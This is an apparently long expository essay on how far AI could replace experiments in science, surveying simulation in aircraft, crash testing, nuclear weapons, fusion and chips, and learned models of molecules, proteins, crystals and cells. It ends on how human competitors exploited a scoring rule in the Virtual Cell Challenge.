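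They also report a reply by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations mostly by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. This shows that the equations can be reached without Einstein's thought experiment about a person falling off a roof. But Einstein couldn't have taken this route in 1911, because quantum field theory rests on decades of later experiments.

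Later results in mathematics make it harder to believe that these models are incapable of abduction. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points by combining techniques from two fields. According to 张, Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, though one built from ideas already in the literature. Shalyt and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI has no fixed limit on creativity, but they find no case of an AI introducing a new principle or mathematical framework in physics. They think the main obstacle is judgement, because it is easier to produce novel ideas than to tell which unusual one deserves years of work. Physicists with this judgement seldom write down how they use it, so models have little to learn from.

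The Ruffian, a newsletter, suggests that great scientists have often relied on convictions that went beyond the data. Michael Faraday, for example, expected separate forces to be connected because he believed God had made nature orderly. Convictions can also mislead. Johannes Kepler's belief that the Sun belonged at the centre helped him, but he also believed, wrongly, that the spacing of the planets followed the five regular solids. He gave up circular orbits only because they differed from Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars by eight arcminutes.

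### Facts that nobody had put together

Most discoveries are much more modest than a new theory of gravity, and reading may be enough to find the idea for some of them. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, was reading two sets of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and less sticky. The other reported that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, often have unusually thick blood. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help them.

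Three years later, American doctors published a trial of fish oil with 32 patients. The oil helped people with the common form of Raynaud's withstand cold for longer, but not people whose symptoms came from another disease. Swanson had found a good idea without a laboratory, but the doctors still needed a trial to learn whom it helped.

An AI that has read all the medical literature could search for such links on a scale no person could manage. Ten thousand topics make about 50 million pairs. If one pair in a thousand looked promising, doctors would have 50,000 proposals to test, and many laboratories already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Better reasoning could rank the proposals and discard the weak ones, which might save more time than the search itself.

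Historians depend much less on new tests, since most of their evidence is in documents. *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026) describes using AI to trace alchemical knowledge and decode 17th-century letters. Breen expects AI to do best on problems that experts have already identified, where the records are fully digitised and someone can clearly prove an answer right or wrong. A person still has to go to the archive to read documents that nobody has scanned.

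Old instrument readings can also contain phenomena that no one has noticed. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and colleagues, searching telescope records from 2001, found the first known fast radio burst, a flash of radio waves that had lasted a few thousandths of a second. Some astronomers suspected interference until other telescopes detected more bursts, and tracing one to its home galaxy required new observations.

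### Fifty years of theory in particle physics

Particle physics has had plenty of theorists but few surprising results since the mid-1970s. By then physicists had completed the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. Colliders later found the particles it predicted, ending with the Higgs boson in 2012. Theorists also proposed many deeper theories. One of them, supersymmetry, gives each known particle a partner, but the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva hasn't found any. One of the few surprises came in 1998, when a detector in Japan showed that neutrinos have mass, which the original Standard Model didn't allow.

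Thousands of people have worked for fifty years on quantum gravity, the attempt to combine general relativity with quantum physics, which is fairly good evidence that better thinking alone wouldn't have settled it. They could all have missed something, as Lorentz did, but the competing theories differ mainly at energies about a million billion times higher than the collider can reach. In *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, Farmer (2026) objects to people who see an AI proof in mathematics and conclude that quantum gravity is next.

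The Large Hadron Collider's records may contain overlooked evidence, but they cover only a small fraction of its collisions. Each second, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times, and the main detectors keep data from only a few thousand of those crossings. Physicists set the selection rules in advance, so nobody can later search the discarded data for a signal that the rules ignored.

### What the historical tests could settle

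Shalyt and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether fundamental physics lacks good thinkers or good data. Researchers could ask the same AI to find the hidden laws of artificial worlds, like those the British funding agency ARIA (2026) has built, and to take historical tests like Hassabis's. If the AI passed both but still found no new theory of the real world, the remaining theories might be too complicated to find or too hard to test.

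A pass would be much more informative than a failure, but also easier to doubt, since a single later textbook leaked into the training data could produce one. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid the need for old text by rewriting known discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. But a model that has read about a discovery may still recognise it when it is reworded.

Hassabis chose general relativity, which Einstein worked out almost entirely by thinking, so even a clean pass on his test would not show how much of science can be done by thought alone. No AI could have worked out in 1911 that neutrinos have mass, because nobody had yet detected a neutrino. A fairer test would take a hundred discoveries at random and check whether the records from ten years before each one already contained enough to make it. None of the 2026 projects attempts this. The result would be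 a first estimate of the share of discoveries that could be made by thought alone. It would not show how much time AI could save on the rest, because a missing measurement might take an afternoon or require a new collider.

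## How often simulation has replaced physical tests in engineering

When existing records don't contain an answer, researchers may still be able to compute it. If simulation could replace most physical tests, AI systems could run most of their experiments on chips, with little waiting. This should work best in engineering, because engineers have had equations for moving air, bending metal and electric circuits for more than a century, and fast computers for about fifty years.

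### Aircraft

While designing the 767, which first flew in 1981, Boeing tested more than 50 wing shapes in wind tunnels. For the 787, Boeing (2003) expected to test a dozen at most. Its engineers could now reject poor designs with computational fluid dynamics, which divides the air into small cells and calculates how it flows between them. Boeing (2004) still planned more than 15,000 hours of wind-tunnel time for the 787.

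Simulation has saved little wind-tunnel time because it works well for only some flight conditions. *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D* (Malik and Bushnell, 2012) cites an industry survey in which simulation cut tunnel hours for cruising flight by about half. But cruise makes up less than a fifth of the aerodynamic work on a large airliner, so halving its tunnel hours saves at most about a tenth of the total. The rest covers take-off and landing with the flaps out, violent manoeuvres, icing and engine failure. In these conditions the air often breaks away from the wing in large eddies, which simulations predict poorly. An aircraft programme therefore still collects between 500,000 and a million data points in wind tunnels.

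*After 40 Years Why Hasn't the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?* (Kraft, 2010) notes that average wind tunnel hours per aircraft rose over three decades, although tunnels became at least four times more efficient. Part of the reason is that aircraft became harder to design. For example, the software that helps fly modern military jets needs accurate data for every condition the jet might meet. Engineers probably used much of what simulation saved them to develop more complicated aircraft. Flight tests of a military aircraft still exposed ten structural flaws on average, even after extensive simulation and ground testing. Fixing them could cost as much as $1 billion and delay a programme by a year or more.

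American rules let a manufacturer show that an airliner flies safely either by flight tests or by calculations "based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing", according to eCFR's *§ 25.21 Proof of compliance*. Manufacturers still do a lot of flight testing. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) lists 976 test flights and more than 2,060 flight hours for the 737-10, a stretched version of an airliner already in service. The 777-9 had flown more than 4,800 hours by July 2026, with half its planned certification testing done, according to Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026).

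However, the flying took only a small part of the time. The 2,060 flight hours amount to 86 days of nonstop flying by one aircraft, but the 737-10 first flew in 2021. During testing, Boeing found rare conditions in which the engine's anti-ice system could overheat, and had to change the design. When the flights ended, Boeing had completed only 32% of its safety assessments, which are mostly analysis and documents.

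Regulators accept calculation for small changes to known aircraft. *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of large antennas on airliner roofs, which manufacturers have certified by calculation since the early 2000s. In June, Aviation Week (2026) described certifying whole aircraft this way as an idea that had yet to materialise.

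Simulation may save more time by reducing the number of design cycles than by replacing tests within a cycle. Malik and Bushnell describe programmes that went through two or three design cycles, each with its own large set of wind tunnel tests, and manufacturers who wanted to need only one.

### Why known equations are not enough

The difficulty with eddies is mainly one of cost. It depends on the Reynolds number, which measures how far a fluid's momentum outweighs its stickiness:

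*Re* = *U* × *L* / *ν*

Here *U* is the speed of the flow, *L* is the size of the object and *ν* is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. A hand moving slowly through the air has a Reynolds number of about 10⁴. The number is about 5 × 10⁷ for the wing of a cruising airliner and above 10⁸ for the fuselage.

In turbulent flow, large eddies break up into smaller ones until viscosity smooths them out. The smallest are roughly *Re*^(3/4) times smaller than the object. A simulation that resolves all of them needs about *Re*^(3/4) cells in each of three directions and about *Re*^(3/4) steps in time. Multiplying the four together gives a cost that grows as *Re*³. (Kraft's rule that doubling the resolution takes 16 times the computing has the same origin, since 2⁴ is 16.)

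Going from 10⁴ to 10⁸ therefore multiplies the computation required by 10¹². If the smaller calculation took an hour, the larger one would take more than a hundred million years on the same machine. If computers doubled in speed every two years, it would take about 80 years before they could run the larger calculation in an hour. OpenAI's 2026 proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down doesn't reduce the computation needed to solve them.

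Engineers instead average out the eddies and add an approximate formula for their effect, with constants fitted to measured flows. This works when the air follows the wing smoothly. For a hard pull-up, Malik and Bushnell show calculated pressures that agree fairly well with wind tunnel measurements near the fuselage but diverge from them towards the wingtip, where the flow has separated from the wing. They concluded that better formulas would require more tunnel tests.

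Better thinking can still reduce the computing that simulations need. Malik and Bushnell report that, over 36 years, better algorithms sped up the solution of one standard physics equation as much as better computers did. An AI might also find a better formula for turbulence in existing data. This would be very valuable to aircraft designers, but someone would have to check the formula on flows that weren't used to develop it.

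To simulate when a brittle part will break, engineers need to know the length of its longest crack. The stress that breaks the part is inversely proportional to the square root of that length, so a crack four times as long halves the part's strength. No equation gives the length, which depends on how the part was cast, machined and handled, so engineers have to inspect the part or break samples. They also have to measure boundary conditions, meaning what happens at the edges of the thing they simulate, such as how tightly a bolt grips.

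### Car crashes

Carmakers have used crash simulations in design for decades, but safety bodies have only recently begun to accept them. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, began applying a procedure for simulated frontal crashes in 2026. The manufacturer simulates five crashes at 35, 50 or 56 km/h, with dummies of three sizes. The Euro NCAP protocol for virtual testing requires it to submit the results at least two weeks before a laboratory runs two of the five on a sled, a rig that jolts the body of the car without crushing it. The other three are normally only simulated. None of them is at a higher speed than the physical tests, and all use the same car and the same family of dummies.

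Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection* (2026) gives sled and virtual tests 10 of the 40 points for frontal impact. Full-scale crash tests account for the other 30, so the simulations add cases to the rating without removing any crash tests.

Klug, Ressi and colleagues (2026), in *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*, describe the trials behind the procedure. Simulated movements of the head and chest matched the sled tests reasonably well, but the lower-leg results did not. The simulations greatly overestimated an index of shin injury for one car and greatly underestimated it for another. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the error came from the model of the dummy, the model of the car or variation between the physical tests, so Euro NCAP left the lower legs out. They also couldn't reproduce one of the simulation's boundary conditions, the position of the seat belt on the small female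 dummy, because the real belt lay slightly further out.

Euro NCAP plans to score simulations of human bodies as well as dummies by 2029. Testers can't put a living person on a crash-test sled, so the human-body results will depend much more heavily on the model than the dummy results.

### Nuclear weapons

Simulation has replaced physical tests most completely in nuclear weapons. The United States carried out its last nuclear test explosion underground in Nevada in September 1992, after more than a thousand tests. Since then, its weapons laboratories have assessed the ageing stockpile with simulations tuned on records of those explosions, and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction.

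But the laboratories have mostly been checking whether a design that once worked still works. The main changes come from aging, and researchers can measure many of them directly. To study old plutonium, for example, they mixed in an isotope that decays faster, which aged the metal about 16 times as quickly. When American officials proposed a new warhead, the W93, they said its nuclear parts would be based on designs that had already been tested. The record is good evidence that simulation can replace repeated tests of a known device, but much weaker evidence that it could replace the first test of a new one.

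Politics also forced the change, and simulation didn't have to be better than testing. Bekemeyer and colleagues note that certification by analysis is already common in nuclear power because physical tests are so dangerous and expensive.

### Fusion at the National Ignition Facility

Weapons scientists applied similar methods to a new problem at the National Ignition Facility in California. The facility's 192 laser beams heat a small metal cylinder, and X-rays from its walls crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel. The aim was ignition, in which fusion reactions heat the fuel enough to keep themselves going. In 2009 the laboratory's head said ignition would come "relatively shortly". Science News' *Ignition Failed* attributes much of that confidence to simulations with more than a million lines of code, which drew on measurements from hundreds of thermonuclear explosions.

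The National Ignition Campaign ended in September 2012 without ignition. Two months earlier, *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) had summarised the views of outside experts. The pressure in the fuel had reached only a third to a half of what ignition required, and scientists had needed to adjust the simulated X-ray energy by up to 60% to match the experiments. The reviewers' greatest concern was that the codes were of limited use for choosing the next experiment. An AI that relies on a wrong simulation will likewise choose the wrong tests, however fast it thinks.

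Later experiments explained much of the error. Simulations had overestimated the fusion yield by three to ten times, according to *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015). The compression was more lopsided than expected, and the thin plastic membrane holding the capsule in place disturbed the compression more than scientists had thought. For one shot, the best earlier two-dimensional simulation gave 15 times the measured yield, while a three-dimensional simulation that included the new effects gave 1.5 times. Most of the missing information was about details of the apparatus, and the scientists found it by running the experiment.

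On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility achieved ignition, releasing 3.15 megajoules from 2.1 megajoules of laser light. This time the forecast was good. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the forecast before the shot put the chance of success above 70%, while Imperial College London gives the forecast as about 50%. One success can hardly show which figure was more accurate. The forecasters had trained a model on simulations and corrected it with results from earlier shots. The new shot also closely resembled one that had nearly ignited in August 2021, but used a slightly thicker capsule and about 8% more laser energy.

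### Chips

Engineers simulate chips more thoroughly than almost anything else, because a mistake in a finished chip can cause months of delay and cost millions of dollars. But Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5% of respondents designing chips for manufacture got a working product from the first version, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* puts the historical figure at about 30%. Siemens sells software for checking chips, and it changed how it recruited respondents after 2022, so the long-run fall is less certain than the recent one.

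Chips are hard to check fully by simulation, mostly because they can do so many things. A circuit with only 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Simulation is also slow. At a thousand clock cycles a second, a simulator needs 35 days to cover one second of a three-gigahertz chip's operation. Engineers use formal proofs and special hardware to check much more, but the first real chip still runs into situations that nobody tested.

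The survey is weak evidence against simulation itself, because designers now put many processors, software and security functions on one chip, and the study doesn't establish which of these changes caused the fall. Making a few physical versions of a device with billions of parts also takes far less work than building and testing each part. But even the most simulated industry still has to wait for at least one round of manufacture, and usually more, which limits how fast it can advance.

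### Learned models of flow and materials

Learned models can give results faster than simulation because they predict the answer from patterns in earlier results instead of solving the equations each time. For cars, researchers have published sets of hundreds of detailed airflow simulations of variations on one body shape, and a model trained on them can estimate the drag of a new variation in seconds. Learned models of the forces between atoms have brought similar gains for materials. These models reproduce the errors of the simulations they were trained on, so they speed up the search for a good design, but the final design still has to be checked.

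The range of the records that a learned model trains on matters as well as their number. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained an AI weather model on records with every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above removed. The model failed to forecast Category 5 storms, predicting far weaker ones instead. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had seen similar storms elsewhere.

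Ordinary simulation is also improving. Aerospace America reports substantial progress in 2025 towards calculating airflow directly during thousands of simulated spacecraft flights, which could remove the need for many of the databases that engineers now build beforehand.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Simulation has cut tests most where it interpolates between tests already done, as with aircraft wings at cruise, roof antennas and old warheads. It has done much worse at extrapolating to conditions unlike any in the data, as at the National Ignition Facility before 2012. US guidance on aircraft structures reflects this difference. The Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.307-1* (2014) lists "Analysis Supported by Previous Test Evidence" among the ways to show that a structure is strong enough.

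The Airbus A380 shows how engineers combine simulation with physical tests. In 2006 they bent the wings of a test aircraft until one broke at about 1.45 times the greatest load expected in service, just short of the required 1.5. The calculations had been off by about 3%. Airbus reinforced the wing and did not have to break another. Engineers are more cautious with a wing unlike earlier ones. NASA and Boeing have been developing a long, thin wing supported by struts, and they tested a scale model of it in a wind tunnel in December 2025.

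Extrapolation sometimes succeeds. In 2012 NASA lowered the Curiosity rover to the surface of Mars on cables from a hovering rocket platform. Nobody could rehearse the whole manoeuvre in Earth's gravity and thick air, so engineers tested the parts separately and simulated the rest, and the landing worked the first time. Physicists first simulated the merger of two black holes in 2005, ten years before detectors recorded a real one, and the signal matched the simulations. They needed almost no measured inputs except the masses and spins, because black holes have no cracks, surface roughness or turbulence. If a system is that simple, or if engineers can test its parts and leave wide margins, a good thinker may be able to skip the full test.

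To show that simulation can extrapolate more generally, forecasters would have to publish predictions before the tests, for designs well outside the range of earlier data, and count the failures along with the successes. Euro NCAP's two-week rule ensures that predictions come before the tests, but not that the designs fall well outside that range. Bekemeyer and colleagues have asked teams to calculate the loads on a roof antenna and state how uncertain they are, with results due in January 2027, but manufacturers already know how to certify such antennas. In a harder trial, several teams would predict how air separates from the strut-braced wing, or the yield of a fusion capsule made from a new material, and then plot their errors against the distance from the nearest earlier test. If the errors stayed small as the distance grew, AI systems could safely skip many rounds of building and testing.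 If they jumped as they did at the National Ignition Facility, every design far from earlier tests would still need its own experiments.

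## Whether learned models of molecules, materials and cells can replace laboratory work

In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that governs electrons. It needs no measured inputs apart from a few constants of nature, which makes molecules look easier to simulate than aircraft. But the equation is hard to solve because its solution depends on the positions of all the electrons at once. A water molecule has ten electrons with three coordinates each, so a table with only ten points along each coordinate would have 10³⁰ entries.

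Chemists therefore use approximate methods. The standard accurate one, coupled cluster theory, first treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others, then adds corrections for pairs and triples of electrons that avoid one another. The slowest step considers every way of moving three electrons from filled orbitals (regions that electrons can occupy) to empty ones. It runs through three lists of filled orbitals and three of empty ones, and for each combination it adds up contributions from a seventh list. All seven lists grow in proportion to the molecule, so the computing time grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size. Doubling the molecule multiplies the time by 2⁷, or 128.

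When computing time grows as the seventh power of the number of atoms, a calculation that takes a minute for ten atoms takes about two hours for twenty, eleven days for forty and four years for eighty. Density functional theory is faster because it works with the overall density of the electrons instead of their separate positions, and its computing time grows roughly as the third power of the number of atoms.

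| Method | Cost when the system doubles | Cost when it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled cluster | 128 times | 10 million times |
| Density functional theory | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| Learned force model | 2 times | 10 times |

The method that needs less computation often gets energies wrong by a few kilocalories per mole. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole changes a predicted reaction rate by a factor of about 5, and an error of three changes it by a factor of about 160. Chemists also have faster versions of coupled cluster theory that neglect distant pairs of electrons, which makes them somewhat less accurate.

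For very small molecules, calculation can already be better than measurement. Methylene consists of one carbon and two hydrogen atoms, and Gerhard Herzberg, a leading spectroscopist, had concluded from the light it absorbs that the three atoms lie in a straight line. In 1970 Charles Bender and Henry Schaefer calculated that the molecule is bent at about 135 degrees. New measurements agreed with them, and Herzberg reinterpreted his spectra. But accurate calculation is much harder for a typical drug molecule, which has a few hundred electrons to methylene's eight.

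### Learned models of atomic forces

A learned force model avoids most of the calculation by imitating its results. Researchers first use density functional theory to calculate the energy of many arrangements of atoms and the force on each atom. They then train a model that looks at each atom's neighbours and gives that atom a share of the energy. The shares add up to the total energy *E*, and the force on atom *i* follows from how *E* changes when the atom moves:

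*E* = *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*ₙ  and  *F*ᵢ = −∂*E*/∂*x*ᵢ

Training adjusts the model until the energies and forces it predicts match the calculated ones. The prediction for each atom depends only on the atoms near it, so doubling the size of the system only doubles the computation.

In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released OMol25, a training set of more than 100 million calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took about six billion hours of processor-core time. Berkeley Lab said that models trained on such data give results of the same quality about 10,000 times faster than the calculations themselves.

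To simulate a chemical process, a computer calculates the forces on the atoms, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. Each step covers only about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, because atoms vibrate so fast. Simulating a microsecond therefore takes a billion steps, or about twelve days if the model takes a millisecond per step. Many proteins take a thousand times longer than a microsecond to change shape, and simulating that would take about 32 years. Each step must finish before the next can start, so simulation also takes serial time. Researchers can avoid some of this delay by running many short simulations in parallel or by pushing the atoms towards the event of interest.

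These models work best on arrangements of atoms similar to those they were trained on. In 2024 Bowen Deng and colleagues found that three general-purpose force models consistently underestimated the energy of unusual arrangements, because their training data came mostly from atoms close to rest. The error was so regular that adding one well-chosen data point, computed rather than measured in a laboratory, could correct much of it.

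Learned models have mostly replaced other computation, such as calculating the force on each atom in a liquid, which chemists generally couldn't measure. They save laboratory work when they let a chemist reject a poor catalyst or battery electrolyte before mixing it, but someone still has to make the remaining candidates and measure how they perform.

### What AlphaFold predicts

AlphaFold predicts only a protein's final shape, without simulating the motion that leads to it. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of measured shapes that opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 when Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. At a commonly quoted cost of about $100,000 each, measuring them again would cost about $17 billion.

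AlphaFold also relies on comparing versions of a protein from many species. Two parts of a protein that touch each other tend to change together as it evolves, because a mutation in one often needs a matching mutation in the other, so AlphaFold can infer which parts touch. Its accuracy drops sharply when it finds fewer than about thirty related sequences, which is often the case for proteins unlike any in nature.

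The evidence that AlphaFold works is unusually good. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have asked teams to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 most of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as a measurement. Engineers still lack advance forecasts of this kind for unfamiliar aircraft and fusion capsules.

A predicted shape leaves out much of what biologists want to know. Some proteins switch between two shapes, and in 2022 Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter found that about 94% of AlphaFold's predictions for such proteins matched only one of the two. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions directly with X-ray measurements and found substantial errors in about 10% of the parts that AlphaFold rated most reliable. A chemist also can't tell from the shape alone how tightly a drug will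 bind to the protein. Newer models, such as Boltz-2 from MIT and the company Recursion, estimate binding strength, but they had to be trained on large collections of measurements of it.

Knowing what a protein does is harder still. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* notes that the UniProt database holds more than 250 million protein sequences, and that experiments have established a function for fewer than 0.1% of them. By contrast, Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) describes an atlas of 6.8 billion proteins with 1.1 billion predicted structures. Without measurements of function, a larger atlas adds little to our knowledge of what a given protein does in the body.

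AlphaFold has eliminated some laboratory work. To solve a structure from X-rays, crystallographers need information that the detector can't record, and they often used to get it by growing a second crystal with heavy atoms in it. A good prediction now usually supplies that information, so they can skip the second crystal but still have to grow the first. Biologists who need only a rough shape, for example to choose which part of a protein to mutate, often skip measuring the structure.

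### Proteins designed to order

Protein designers work backwards, starting with a shape that should fit a target and looking for a protein that folds into it. Before about 2022, they had to make and test tens of thousands of designs for each target, and usually fewer than 1% bound to it. RFdiffusion, a learned model from the University of Washington, raised the rate to 19% in 2023. DeepMind's AlphaProteo achieved rates between 9% and 88% in 2024, depending on the target.

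These are all specialised tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 proposed how a small protein might touch its target, then wrote programs to search for shapes that would make that contact. Specialised models then chose the amino acids that make up the protein and picked which designs to test.

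The company Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. That rate is lower than RFdiffusion's 19%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), though laboratories choose different targets and require different signal strengths to count a design as binding. AlphaProteo had reached 9% to 33% on the same five targets.

The hits were spread very unevenly across the targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 hits for IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. At the average rate, a laboratory would have to test 26 designs to have a 95% chance of at least one hit. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each target, the rate for TrkA was about 1.6%, and the laboratory would have to test about 190. At a rate of 0.1%, which was common before learned models, it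 would have to test about 3,000.

One round of making and measuring proteins is still needed, and it takes about as long for 26 designs as for 3 because a few dozen tests fit on one small plate. Models have therefore shortened this stage mainly by narrowing the search. Biohub, the research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, says that the computer search for proteins against five targets in cancer and immunology took days instead of months.

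GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from a protein that already worked. In a second experiment, the models rewrote the loops that six small antibodies use to bind their target, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) still bound. For five antibodies already used as treatments, 179 of 272 rewritten pieces (66%) still bound. The success rate for new designs was 11%. This fits the pattern in engineering, where predictions are most reliable close to something that has already passed a test.

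Binding is only an early step towards a medicine. The protein must also avoid binding to thousands of other proteins, last in the blood, change the course of the disease and do no harm, and the November experiments tested none of this. Computer scores cannot replace these tests. OpenAI's latest internal model met the criteria of a design benchmark in 43.7% of attempts, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but the benchmark checks designs by calculation. OpenAI's earlier *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, on designing proteins for cell rejuvenation, described such evaluations as "often of limited value".

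### Crystals that nobody has made

Chemists looking for new materials face a similar search. Most combinations of elements do not form a new compound, and chemists used to find out which ones do by mixing powders, heating them and examining the result. A crystal is stable if its atoms would not release energy by rearranging into a mixture of other compounds. A computer can check this by calculating the energies of the crystal and of those other compounds.

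In 2023 DeepMind published GNoME, a learned model that makes it much faster to check whether a crystal is stable. GNoME predicted the energies of candidate crystals, and researchers recalculated the most promising ones with density functional theory and added the results to the training data. Over several rounds, the share of its candidates that the calculation found stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%. The final list contained about 381,000 new stable crystals, compared with about 48,000 known before.

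DeepMind reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which is fairly strong evidence that the method can find real materials. These are only 0.2% of the list, but hardly anyone had tried to make the rest, so that figure is not a success rate. At one crystal a day, a single laboratory would need over a thousand years to try them all.

The compounds' novelty is more doubtful. In 2024 Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which are impractical for products.

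Heat also makes some predictions misleading. GNoME's energies apply at absolute zero, where every atom has its own place. Chemists make most such materials at around 1,000°C, where similar atoms swap places. For two elements in equal amounts, the mixing lowers the free energy, which decides what forms at a given temperature, by

*k* × *T* × ln 2 ≈ 0.078 electronvolts per mixed atom

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is 1,300 kelvin. GNoME's typical error was 0.011 electronvolts per atom, about a seventh as much. A more accurate model of the same kind would not help, because the missing term is not in the calculations that it learns from. Some of the "new" ordered crystals may therefore come out of the furnace as familiar disordered ones, a mistake that critics also found in the results of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley.

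The same thing happened to a crystal from MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposes materials with a chosen property. Microsoft asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and its partners made the suggested compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen and measured 169, so the prediction was decent. But the tantalum and chromium atoms were mixed, and the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that another laboratory had reported this disordered compound in 1972.

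Stability is also a poor guide to what chemists can make. Diamond is unstable at ordinary pressure, yet people have mined it for thousands of years, while some stable compounds never form because their ingredients get stuck in another arrangement first. Materials models now do most of the search for stable combinations. The delays now come from synthesis, where finding a recipe may take many attempts, and then from measuring strength, conductivity and wear, which depend on grains and defects that the predicted crystal doesn't have.

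### Virtual cells

A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a cell responds to a change, such as a drug or the loss of a gene. The usual test case is an experiment called Perturb-seq. Researchers use a form of the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene in each cell, with different genes in different cells, then measure the RNA in every cell to see which other genes have become more or less active. If a model could predict the results, biologists could try thousands of changes on a computer and test only the most promising in the laboratory.

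The first careful comparisons were discouraging. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models, five of which had been trained in advance on large collections of cells. The test data covered 100 genes that researchers had made more active in a line of leukaemia cells, one at a time, and 124 pairs of those genes. The models saw the effects of the single genes and had to predict those of the pairs. They competed with a rule that needs no training:

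change from A and B together = change from A + change from B

Every model had a substantially larger error than the sum of the two genes' separate effects. The sum predicts well because the genes in a pair mostly act independently. Out of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and an affected gene, only 5,035, or 4%, differed clearly from it. Biologists would want a model for these exceptions, since addition already predicts the rest, but the deep models were no better at finding them than a rule that predicted no change at all.

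The models did no better on single genes that had not been altered in their training data. According to preLights, a site where biologists comment on new papers, two of the models failed to beat a simple linear model on three datasets. The linear model improved when it was given data from gene-silencing experiments in a different cell line, whereas pretraining on millions of undisturbed cells helped very little. Undisturbed cells show which genes are active together, but not which genes cause the others to change.

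*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes the deep models' poor results to how they were scored. Most genes hardly respond to any one change. If 30 genes out of 20,000 respond, a model that predicts no response at all is right about 99.85% of them, and the 30 misses barely affect an average over all the genes. The paper compares 13 scoring methods across 14 datasets by checking how well each distinguishes a nearly perfect prediction from an uninformative one. On the scores that pass this check, the deep models beat the simple averages and linear rules, and in some cases the sum of single effects.

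This reply is convincing about the scores, but beating a rule that contains no information about the gene in question is a weak test. It shows that the models have learned something about cells. They can replace an experiment only if their predictions come close enough to its result, and the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, set up a public contest to find out how close they come.

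### The Virtual Cell Challenge

For its first Virtual Cell Challenge, Arc Institute silenced 300 genes, one per cell, in a line of human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. It gave competitors part of the results and asked them to predict the rest. More than 1,200 teams submitted entries. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models did not consistently beat naive baselines on every measure.

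The organisers scored entries in three ways. One checked whether a model had named the right set of responding genes, another measured the average error over all genes, and the last asked whether the predicted response to silencing a gene lay closer to the measured response for that gene than to the responses for the other genes. Competitors soon found that they could raise the last score by exaggerating. Suppose a model predicts a change *p* for each gene, the measured change is *t*, and the competitor multiplies every prediction by a large number *m*. The distance between them becomes

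Σ |*m* × *p* − *t*| = *m* × Σ |*p*| − Σ sign(*p*) × *t*

The first term on the right is the same whichever measured response the judges compare the prediction with, so it can't affect the ranking. The rest depends on the predicted direction of each gene's change but not its size. Exaggerated predictions do badly on average error, but teams weren't penalized for scoring worse than the baseline on that measure, so the best teams ignored it.

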